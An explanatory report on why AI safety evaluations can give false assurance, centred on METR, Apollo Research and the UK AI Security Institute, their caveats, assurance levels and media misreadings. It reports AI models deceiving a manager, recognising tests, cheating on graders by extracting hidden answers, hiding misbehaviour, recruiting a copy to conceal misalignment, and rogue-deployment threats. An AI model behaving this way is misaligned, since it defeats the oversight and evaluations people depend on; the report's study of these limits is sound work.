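# How AI Evaluators Try to Avoid Giving False Assurance

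## How a safety evaluation can give false assurance

Several organisations outside the AI industry, called evaluators in this report, test the most capable ("frontier") AI models or review what developers claim about the models' safety. Developers are the companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Evaluators often test a model shortly before its release and publish some of what they find. They look for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for behaviour the developer did not intend, such as deceiving the user.

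An evaluation gives false assurance when the fact that it happened, or the way it is worded, makes people more confident in a model's safety than the evidence supports. A finding of no danger is harder to interpret than a finding of danger, and people often take it for proof that the model is safe. Even just hearing that an outside body tested a model may reassure someone who never learns what the body looked for, how long it had, or what it found.

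Testing is still useful. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that British and American government testers have found safety problems before release, and that the developers then fixed them. But other people can conclude too much from a test that finds no problems.

### Who does the testing

The field is small: a few dozen organisations worldwide, by one estimate from inside it. Three of them come up more than any others.

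METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little human help, and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it in 2022 as ARC Evals, part of a larger research centre, and it became a separate organisation in December 2023, according to a TIME profile. METR gets most of its funding from donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. In 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. One of its staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

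Apollo Research focuses on "scheming", which it defines as an AI system covertly pursuing aims that conflict with those its makers intended. According to its *About Apollo*, it tested OpenAI's o1 model before the model's release in 2024 and ran evaluations for all the major developers in 2025. Apollo Research (2026) then announced its change from a nonprofit project into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It now also offers a tool for monitoring AI coding agents.

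The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology department. The government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in February 2025. According to its *About* page, it has a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and access to leading models before their public release. It cannot block a release. In its first account of its methods, the AI Safety Institute (2024) called itself a secondary check rather than a regulator and said it was not responsible for what developers decide to release.

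That account also describes the main kinds of test. Automated question sets give a quick but shallow measure of what a model knows. In red-teaming, experts spend time with the model and try to get dangerous help from it or break its safeguards. Uplift studies test whether people do better at a harmful task with the model than with existing tools such as a search engine. In agent evaluations, the tester gives the model tools and a goal that takes many steps, and records how far it gets.

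### An evaluation is not an audit

All of these tests are evaluations, which measure something about a model. An audit is stronger because the auditor verifies a developer's claims against a standard, has access to evidence that the public cannot see, and has a duty to report the outcome. Brundage and colleagues define auditing in roughly the same way, and by their definition frontier AI auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025. They propose four levels of audit, ranked by how much the auditor must take on trust. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they judge the top two levels unachievable with present methods. They give a few recent exercises as early examples of the lowest level, including METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR has denied, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that its early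 tests of GPT-4 and Claude were audits.

Developers bring in outside experts for different reasons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, lists three: to confirm work the developer has already done, to examine the same safety claim by other methods, and to supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks. A biologist who helps a company write better test questions, for example, does useful work but doesn't check any safety claim. The statement "outside experts tested the model" would be true in all three cases, so readers can't tell from it whether anyone checked a safety claim.

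### What a clean result is worth

When an evaluator tests whether a model can do something dangerous, a single success settles the question, and the evaluator can keep the record. A failure has several possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have phrased the request badly, supplied poor tools or run out of time. The model may also have recognised the test and behaved differently because of it.

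For the British government's AI summit in 2023, Apollo Research built a demonstration in which a language model played a stock trader at a fictional company. The researchers told the model that insider trading was illegal, put it under pressure with news that the company was close to bankruptcy, and then had a simulated colleague pass it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently denied having inside information when its manager asked. This shows that such a model can deceive the person it works for, but not how often it would do so in real use, and the AI Safety Institute warned against treating the results as a real-world rate. If the model had behaved perfectly in every run, the researchers would have learned only that this story, with this amount of pressure, did not bring out deception. The model might still have deceived its manager under other conditions.

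Failures at a task raise the same problem. At the same summit, the institute showed METR's work on an agent instructed to steal a student's login details. The agent made a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but got stuck setting up an account to send it from. That failure could be read as a limit on the model or as an obstacle that a slightly better tool would have removed.

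The remedy, which evaluators call elicitation, is to try to get a model to show its full ability. TIME reported in early 2024 that METR's researchers searched for the prompts that worked best, added helpful tools, and trained the model further on the skills the task needed. If the model still came nowhere near the dangerous ability, METR was fairly confident that neither it nor a slightly stronger model would have that ability. Barnes expected that confidence to shrink as models improved.

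Suppose that 20 of 100 models have a dangerous property, and that a test detects it 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The test would catch 12 of the 20 dangerous models and pass the other 8, along with the 80 harmless ones. A model that passes therefore still has an 8 in 88 chance, or 9.1%, of being dangerous, compared with 20% before testing.

If the test detects the property only 20% of the time, it catches four of the 20 dangerous models and misses 16. Of the 96 models that pass, 16 are therefore dangerous, or 16.7%, compared with 20% before the test. A pass should barely change a reader's belief about whether a model is dangerous.

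In general, with a prior chance *p* and a detection rate *d*, and still with no false alarms, the chance that remains after a clean result is

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

At either detection rate, a positive result would make it certain that the model is dangerous. But for a negative result to lower the chance of danger from 20% to below 1%, the test would have to catch about 96% of dangerous models.

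The same figures show how large false assurance can be. A reader who thinks the test catches 60% of dangerous cases when it catches 20% will estimate the chance of danger at 9.1% instead of 16.7%, and one who takes the clean result as proof of safety will estimate it at zero.

More testing helps, but less than one might hope. If a second test also detects 60%, and its misses are independent of the first test's, two clean results lower the chance from 9.1% to 3.8%. But two evaluators with the same few days, the same restricted access and similar techniques will tend to miss the same things. If the second test misses every model that the first one missed, the chance stays at 9.1%.

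*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that current evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and so should not be the main ground for calling a system safe. The arithmetic supports a somewhat milder conclusion. A clean result from a good test is evidence of safety, and the drop from 20% to 9.1% is useful. But *d* is usually unknown, because measuring it requires a supply of models known to have the dangerous property, and such models are scarce for dangers that have not yet appeared.

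Some evaluators still see value in reassuring findings. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, said it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the test settings. He also said there was now fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat at a task, they do not do so to pursue some long-term goal. These statements are compatible because a reassuring conclusion can rest on a lot of evidence about one narrow question and still give little information about related ones.

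The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' own industry body, lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among common flaws in safety reasoning. Strictly, an evaluation that finds no problem does provide some evidence that there is none, but how much depends on how likely the evaluation was to detect the problem if it existed.

### From the test to public belief

To judge a clean result, then, a reader needs some idea of how good the test was. This information is also the most likely to get lost as the result passes through five stages, each of which can introduce a different error.

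A safety evaluation can give false assurance when limited access leads the evaluator to test too little or the wrong thing. The developer decides which version of the model the evaluator sees, for how long and how deeply. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators get only the access an ordinary user has, and that developers frequently update a system without letting anyone outside reassess it. Even evaluators with early access have little time. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release, reduced the scope of its work, and then got only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard on minimum testing conditions, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

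An otherwise sound test can also give false assurance if it is run too late. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI says its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The behaviour arose much earlier in development, before the version that outsiders normally receive existed. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it was arguing for deeper access for evaluators like itself, but the point about timing does not depend on that interest.

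Evaluators accept such terms because they have little to bargain with. No law requires developers to give them access, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends outside evaluation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms".

During the test itself, the evaluator can fail to draw out an ability the model has, or can measure something other than the danger in question. The Frontier Model Forum notes that questions about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon, and that hacking exercises may reward puzzle-solving rather than skill at real attacks. Such a mismatch can overstate a risk as easily as understate it. Red-teaming has its own weakness, since its results depend heavily on the skill of the people doing it.

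After the evaluation, someone writes a report, which someone else often has to clear, and the error at this stage is omission. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant deeper access under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what is published. An outsider cannot tell whether anyone softened or withheld an unwelcome finding. Omissions can have sensible reasons, but they still leave the reader unable to estimate *d*. The AI Safety Institute explained in a review of its first year that it could not release all its results because they often contain sensitive material, and it has kept details of its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the test.

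The developer then summarises the evaluation, usually in a system card, the document it publishes with a new model. This summary tends to leave out the conditions attached to a result. Brundage and colleagues describe cards that mention outside evaluators only in the abstract, omit the method, and in some cases do not name the evaluator, which leaves readers with nobody to ask for details. Readers still learn that outsiders tested the model, and this reassures them.

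Last, journalists and officials who repeat a result can turn "we did not find it" into "it is not there". Early on, politicians already expected tests to show more than they could. In October 2023 President Biden said that companies must share independent test results to "prove they pose no national security or safety risk". No test that anyone has described could prove that, and METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME a few months later that the evaluations were not ready. Biden was describing what he expected of future tests, not misreporting a past one, but an official who expects proof is likely to read a clean result as proof.

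Official summaries can also be accurate and still leave a rosier impression than the findings. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced "huge strides" in the safeguards on AI models. The time the institute's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen about forty-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. But testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. The announcement reported this in the first half of the sentence that praised the strides, so a journalist could base a headline on either half.

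This last stage can also exaggerate a model's capabilities instead of its safety. METR publishes a "time horizon" for AI models, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Many people mistake it for the time a model can work alone. In a note from METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors complained that readers overstate its precision and draw conclusions the evidence does not fully support. Those readers think the models are more capable than the data show.

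Accountants have long faced a version of this problem, which they call the expectations gap. The public believes that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors undertake to do much less. Brundage and colleagues note that the gap has persisted through major reforms of the profession. If it persists there, despite professional standards and legal duties, it would be surprising if AI evaluation escaped it. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried to prevent this misunderstanding by insisting that its tests are not "government safety certificates". It has also judged the science too young for independent evaluations to certify anything.

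### Safety-washing and audit-washing

False assurance can arise without anyone intending it or gaining from it, as when an official misreads a careful report. Safety-washing is the use of safety work to make a company or product look safer than it is, whether or not the people who did the work intend this. An evaluator can therefore contribute to safety-washing by writing an accurate report that a developer then uses as advertising.

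In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025), Manheim, Martin and colleagues think that companies' audits of themselves easily become safety-washing. They prefer external audits, but only against credible standards, and they do not consider industry-written standards credible. They think a weak audit can do active harm by undermining other efforts to hold companies to account.

"Audit-washing" is an older term for a closely related worry. *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (Goodman and Trehu, 2022), written two months before the release of ChatGPT, discusses software that public agencies and firms use to make decisions about people. Governments had begun to require audits of such systems, hoping to hold their owners accountable for harm. Goodman and Trehu warned that "audit" had no settled meaning, which let a firm claim the credit of an audit after a check of almost any depth.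 Developers of frontier models can use the word "evaluated" in the same way, though it implies even less scrutiny than "audited".

### Four practices against it

Evaluators use four main voluntary practices to keep their work from misleading people in these ways, though none is universal. They state in their reports what the results do not show. They report poor test conditions and sometimes decline to draw a conclusion. They keep a contractual right to publish their findings without the developer's approval. Some, including METR, refuse developers' money so that their funding does not depend on pleasing the companies whose models they test.

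## Saying what a result does not show

METR said that its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude were not audits, and it gave specific reasons. It had done the tests under nondisclosure agreements, so it was neither allowed nor required to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect a release decision. METR also lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 system card that the testers could not train the model further and never saw the released version, which had improved on some of the weaknesses that limited earlier versions.

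METR later explained in an online discussion that it had published the denial partly to avoid accidental safety-washing. It wanted to dispel the idea that it officially oversaw all the major developers and would tell the public if anything really concerning was happening. METR had never meant to claim this, so an evaluator may have to deny even things it never said.

METR still issues such disclaimers, even though it now gets much better access. In June 2026, it told readers not to treat its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as "robust formal oversight or accountability" (METR, 2026).

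The British government's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) made a similar statement in its first account of its methods, writing that its evaluations were "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety" and that it did not aim to designate any system as safe. It also gave no warranty that its feedback to developers was accurate. UK AISI later added a technical reason in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, writing that its staff had a long way to go before they could claim to draw out everything a determined user might get from a model.

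General statements like these help prevent the worst misreading, but they apply equally to careful and careless tests, so they don't help a reader tell one from the other. To do that, a reader needs to know what the evaluator examined, what follows from the result, how large the measurement error is, and what the evaluator accepted without checking.

### Which risks, which model and when

In late 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, because of concerns that AI systems might speed up AI research more than tenfold or engage in "rogue replication", in which a system acquires the resources to run without human support and avoids being shut down. METR then listed what it had not assessed: the model's alignment (whether its aims match those its makers intended), deliberate misuse, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, ability to persuade people, and the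 effects of widespread use on society.

METR also left out the risk of sabotage by the model inside the company that developed it, which it had assessed for GPT-5 a few months earlier. It explained that it had found it harder to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover, and that a convincing assessment might need much closer cooperation with the developer. Without that explanation, a reader might have assumed that METR considered the risk unimportant.

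A result also applies only to certain models. In a footnote to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers noted that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report made claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Their review therefore did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. Someone who heard only that METR had reviewed the report could easily have assumed that the review covered Anthropic's strongest model.

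Findings can also become outdated. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally during a single month. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made one that was hard to stop. METR expected this to change substantially within months, so citing the finding a year later as a description of current agents would be a misuse of it.

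Brundage and colleagues describe a broader mistake, which they call an abstraction error, where people draw the wrong conclusion about a company even though the auditor was right about the system it examined. A developer may have a well-controlled public product but also internal tools with far wider permissions. It may change a product after the audit by connecting a new tool or loosening a filter, while the underlying model stays the same. Or it may protect its public service well but store the model elsewhere, where it is easier to steal. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to attach explicit conditions to their findings, and each finding to lapse automatically once its conditions no longer hold.

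### What follows from a clean result

A result may support less than it seems to, even within its proper scope. UK AISI has found that a model's performance varies greatly between areas of hacking, so a poor score in one area does not show that the model would give little help in another.

Harder cases concern alignment. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the conclusion but judged Anthropic overconfident in parts of the argument.

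Their main objection was to a three-step argument. Anthropic had tested how Opus 4 behaved and concluded that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Those tests would be weak evidence if the model recognised them and behaved well because it was being tested. Anthropic thought it could largely rule this out because Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so a deceptive strategy should show up in its chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem.

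METR mostly accepted the claim about complex tasks, but recognising a test may be a simple task. A model could learn during training to do it without writing anything down. It could also learn in the same way not to mention misaligned aims. If so, Anthropic's evidence about complex tasks does not apply to either behaviour.

METR had a related doubt about experiments in which researchers deliberately give a model a hidden flaw and ask auditors to find it. The auditors had succeeded, but the flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger, so METR thought the results revealed little about whether Anthropic would catch a rare or sophisticated one. The experiments had measured *d*, the detection rate in the earlier arithmetic, on easy cases, but the argument depends on its value for hard ones.

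METR still agreed that the risk was low, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and because of METR's experience with earlier models. Neither reason will necessarily hold for a more capable successor.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6 and again disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were. This time it also pointed to some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and it thought they might have missed more. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have this evidence when it decided to release the model.

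After evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that a better-looking result from a future model might worry it more than Sol's did. METR knew that Sol sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and did so fairly openly. It took some comfort from this, since a developer that notices and reports crude misbehaviour would probably notice something worse. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, they might be better aligned or might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

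One could object that no result would reassure METR, because it would treat even good behaviour as suspicious. I think this objection is only partly fair. If a test can't detect bad behaviour, a clean result doesn't change the chance of danger, and METR would also no longer have the evidence it has now that detection works. METR did say that deep access to the developer's internal systems could distinguish the two explanations, but ordinary testing before release does not provide that access.

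### How far to trust the number

The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation is also a clear case of an evaluator publishing numbers and telling readers not to rely on them. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon. To measure a time horizon, METR gives a model many software tasks, each with an estimate of how long a skilled person would need. It then fits a curve to the success rates and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

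Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal METR's grading tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts.

| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
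|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The top of the resulting range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

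METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it rested largely on evidence other than the measurement METR had set out to make.

The same problem had been minor only months before. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate by about 40%, to 3 hours 50 minutes, and removing seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR said neither change would affect its conclusions. For Sol, the choice about cheating shifted the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

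This also makes it harder to check METR's earlier reassurance. In the Codex-Max report, METR projected that, if the trend held, OpenAI's models would reach a time horizon of at most about 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. The standard estimate for Sol in June, on an updated set of tasks, was 11.3 hours, which would fit that projection, but the other two estimates would be far above it.

Sometimes an evaluator knows the direction of an error but not its size. The AI Security Institute uses a monitor to find cases where models cheat in its hacking tests. The monitor may miss some, so the institute asks readers to treat the rates it reports as lower bounds, which means that a low rate doesn't prove that cheating is rare.

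### What the evaluator took on trust

Evaluators need some information that only the developer has, such as how it trained the model and what its staff saw in the process. When evaluating GPT-5, METR began to write down its assumptions and ask the developer to confirm them, which it calls an assurance checklist. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

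METR described the procedure in most detail when it used it on Anthropic. It began by working out which assumptions its conclusion depended on. Those that METR put to Anthropic included:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant dangerous ability.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in tests at any point in training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught it.
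- Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought, which could teach it to keep quiet.
- METR's access was good enough to get performance comparable to the best that Anthropic had seen internally.

If any of these assumptions is false, a clean result gives less assurance than it appears to. Anthropic said whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explained its answer. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, which would give anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object.

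METR then asked for more detail on the accuracy of Anthropic's monitoring, a "deceptive AI" persona that appeared in early versions of the model, the increase in computing power between models, the training pressure on the chain of thought, and whether any employee had blown the whistle.

One of these questions exposed a mistake. Anthropic first answered that its training put only negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR later attributed the mistake to miscommunication inside Anthropic. An outsider probably could not have found the error by testing the model, so this is good evidence that the checklist can catch honest mistakes.

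The evidence that METR's process can catch dishonest answers is much weaker. METR planned to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, and Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in ten of the relevant staff knew an answer was false and would say so, a single randomly chosen interviewee would have a 10% chance of exposing it, and METR would need 22 interviews for a 90% chance.

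METR could not directly verify Anthropic's computing estimates. When it announced the review, it said it had to assume good faith on many claims, and that its current practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. This limitation matters more as models become more dangerous, because developers then have a stronger motive to hide bad news.

How useful a checklist is to readers also depends on what the evaluator publishes. For Anthropic, METR published the questions but not the answers. OpenAI reviewed the GPT-5 report before publication. Lucas Sato of METR said the redactions included further details and specific wording of the checklist, but that none had affected METR's conclusions.

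The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report is more useful in this respect. In it, METR listed each key assumption next to a summary of what OpenAI had said to support it. METR said that it had not verified these statements and was assuming they were true. For example, OpenAI claimed to have shared every technique it knew of that would drastically improve the model's performance. If that is false, METR's estimate of the model's ability could be too low.

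### Assurance levels

All these caveats depend on the evaluator choosing to write them and the reader looking for them. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would instead give every audit a stated grade. Financial auditors already make a similar distinction between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance. The table shows what an auditor should be able to detect at each level.

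| Level | Typical length | What it should detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Careless safety practices; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
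| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception through compromised monitoring, collusion or tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading detection |

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one the public is using. At AAL-3, the auditor may examine any part of the company. At AAL-4, several independent teams would also verify the computing hardware and make unannounced inspections.

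Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 would cost $1 million or more, and the levels above would cost several million dollars a year.

A grade of this kind would answer the question about trust better than most free-text caveats do, because any informed reader would know from "AAL-1" that the auditor had not tried to rule out lying. People could also use the grades to compare audits of different companies. The other caveats would still be needed. An auditor who graded the Sol evaluation would still have had to explain three incompatible estimates. Brundage and colleagues include the length of the test and the kind of access in the sentence that states their sample AAL-1 finding.

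Grades could also create a new misunderstanding, because an assurance level measures the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. But most people who see "AAL-3, high assurance" in an announcement will probably take it as a good mark for safety.

### When caveats leave nothing to act on

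Too much hedging makes a report less useful. An official who has to decide whether a model needs restrictions learns little from a statement that the tests were not comprehensive and the science is young, because the official could have guessed both before the evaluation began.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, made a similar criticism in *Safety first?*, published the week before the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. It suggested that the UK government's evaluators were so far failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems are safe. Only a few months earlier, those evaluators had said that they did not aim to call any system safe. The institute wanted evaluations of AI in particular settings, carried out with each sector's regulators, and legal powers in place of voluntary access, rather than simply more confident statements from the evaluators. That seems right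 to me as far as it goes, since evaluators should say when their evidence is thin, but somebody still has to get better evidence.

Caveats are more useful when evaluators grade how serious each one is. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR graded every disagreement as minor, significant or critical, where "critical" meant serious enough to put the main conclusion in doubt. An earlier version of the review contained 17 minor and six significant issues. The final version, written after Anthropic had revised its report, contained nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones. Some of these issues were new. An official with no technical training can see from the grades that METR had real objections and that they did not overturn the result.

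A caveat is also more useful when it names something people can watch for. METR's forecast about OpenAI's next models applied only if there was no algorithmic breakthrough and no especially large increase in computing power. OpenAI would know if either had happened, and a regulator could require the company to say so.

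## What happens to caveats when others quote them

Few people read an evaluator's own report, so most will see a caveat only if the developer or journalist who summarises the report keeps it. Summaries of METR's 2026 assessments of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 differed considerably in how well they kept the caveats. Three assessments by one evaluator are far too few to measure how often summaries keep caveats, so these cases only illustrate how caveats get lost.

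### How a narrow test comes to sound broad

On the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation, which it called preliminary. METR had access to the model for ten business days and tested its capabilities on five tasks. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR said it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or assessing the model's alignment.

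METR's text also appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but the card's executive summary reduces the outside work to one sentence. Anthropic first judged that the model was far from replacing its researchers, and that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It then wrote that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination".

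That sentence is probably accurate but not very informative. METR had asked about "dramatic" acceleration, and depending on what counts as dramatic, finding none might not rule out a doubling. Even a test too weak to detect anything would produce a result consistent with Anthropic's judgment.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) named METR and Frontier Design as outside evaluators that had tested the model before release. In the next sentence, it reported that Opus 5.5 had done better than any earlier model on Anthropic's own alignment test. A reader could easily assume that METR had helped establish this, although METR had said that it did not assess alignment.

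News coverage made the wording stronger still. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5* said in a passage on safety that the model "has been tested thoroughly", including by METR. Anthropic's sentence about the outside evaluators had not claimed this, and METR had used the word "preliminary". The article mentioned none of METR's limits. It also attributed Anthropic's blog post to OpenAI at one point, so the writer was probably rushed rather than trying to flatter anyone.

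In 2021 HireVue, a company that sells software for scoring job candidates' video interviews, announced in a press release that an audit had found its assessments to work as advertised on fairness and bias. HireVue had hired ORCAA, an auditing firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to do the audit. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution objected in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021) that the auditors had examined only one specific use of the software, and not the facial analysis or the predictions of employee performance that critics had attacked. Readers had to accept HireVue's conditions on the use of the report before downloading it, but the press release came with no such conditions, so the broad claim could spread much more easily than the narrow finding.

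### When the caveat is the news

METR's main caveat about GPT-5.6 Sol was that none of its three time-horizon estimates was robust, and news coverage preserved this caveat much better. eWeek put it in the headline, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* also reported it clearly, along with METR's warning that a better-behaved successor might be more worrying. Journalists had a reason to keep the caveat, because a model that cheats so much that nobody can score it is newsworthy.

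Even so, The Decoder wrote in a subheading that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview "still leads". Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Sol falls behind it only if METR counts cheating as failure, and the other two ways of counting put Sol far ahead. The Decoder used one of these figures to rank the models just after reporting that METR trusted none of them.

R&D World made the opposite mistake. METR published all three estimates and still reached a conclusion about the model, but R&D World reported that METR could not produce a number and had abandoned the result.

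The Decoder also left out METR's statement that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight, and did not mention that OpenAI had to approve the text. These caveats are less newsworthy than the cheating, but they matter as much to a reader deciding how far to trust METR's conclusion.

In its own account, OpenAI claims more than METR concluded. The introduction to OpenAI's system card says that no GPT-5.6 model reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR concluded only that Sol did not meet the higher "Critical" threshold. A model that reached "High" but not "Critical" would be consistent with METR's conclusion but not with OpenAI's claim. Someone who read both statements quickly would probably think METR had confirmed OpenAI's claim.

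### Distortion in the other direction

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and its system card weeks before METR finished reviewing the model's sabotage risk, so the card could not summarise that review. METR broadly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but the website FoxxeLabs titled its article on the review *Major Safety Issues Found in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 Following Independent Review*. The article reported METR's agreement further down, but anyone who saw only the headline would have thought that METR had found the model dangerous. FoxxeLabs is a weak source and probably had few readers, so I would not take it as typical of the press.

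METR made a more serious criticism in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It did not think the report adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. A company or journalist could truthfully write "METR reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment of Opus 4.6" about either review, although METR accepted the conclusion in only one of them.

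Evaluators also lose detail when they shorten their own work. A few months after evaluating GPT-5, METR summarized the result in one sentence of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, saying that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or rogue replication. The sentence keeps those two risks and the qualifier "incremental", but it leaves out sabotage, which METR had also assessed, and does not mention that METR had relied on OpenAI's answers to its assurance checklist. In a progress report for general readers, METR (2025) did mention the checklist, and warned that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

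### The chart that outran its error bars

METR is best known for its chart of time horizons, which shows each model as a dot on a rising line. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, described how the dot for Opus 4.6 added to the impression that progress was accelerating. It stood at 12 hours, twice the figure for the previous leader, released only two months earlier. But moving the cursor over the dot revealed a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR had already insisted on Twitter that METR staff "really mean it" when they call the measurement extremely noisy.

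In January 2026, a METR researcher listed common misreadings of the chart and used Claude Opus 4.5 as an example. METR had estimated the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it made little sense to care whether one model was 10% or 20% ahead of another.

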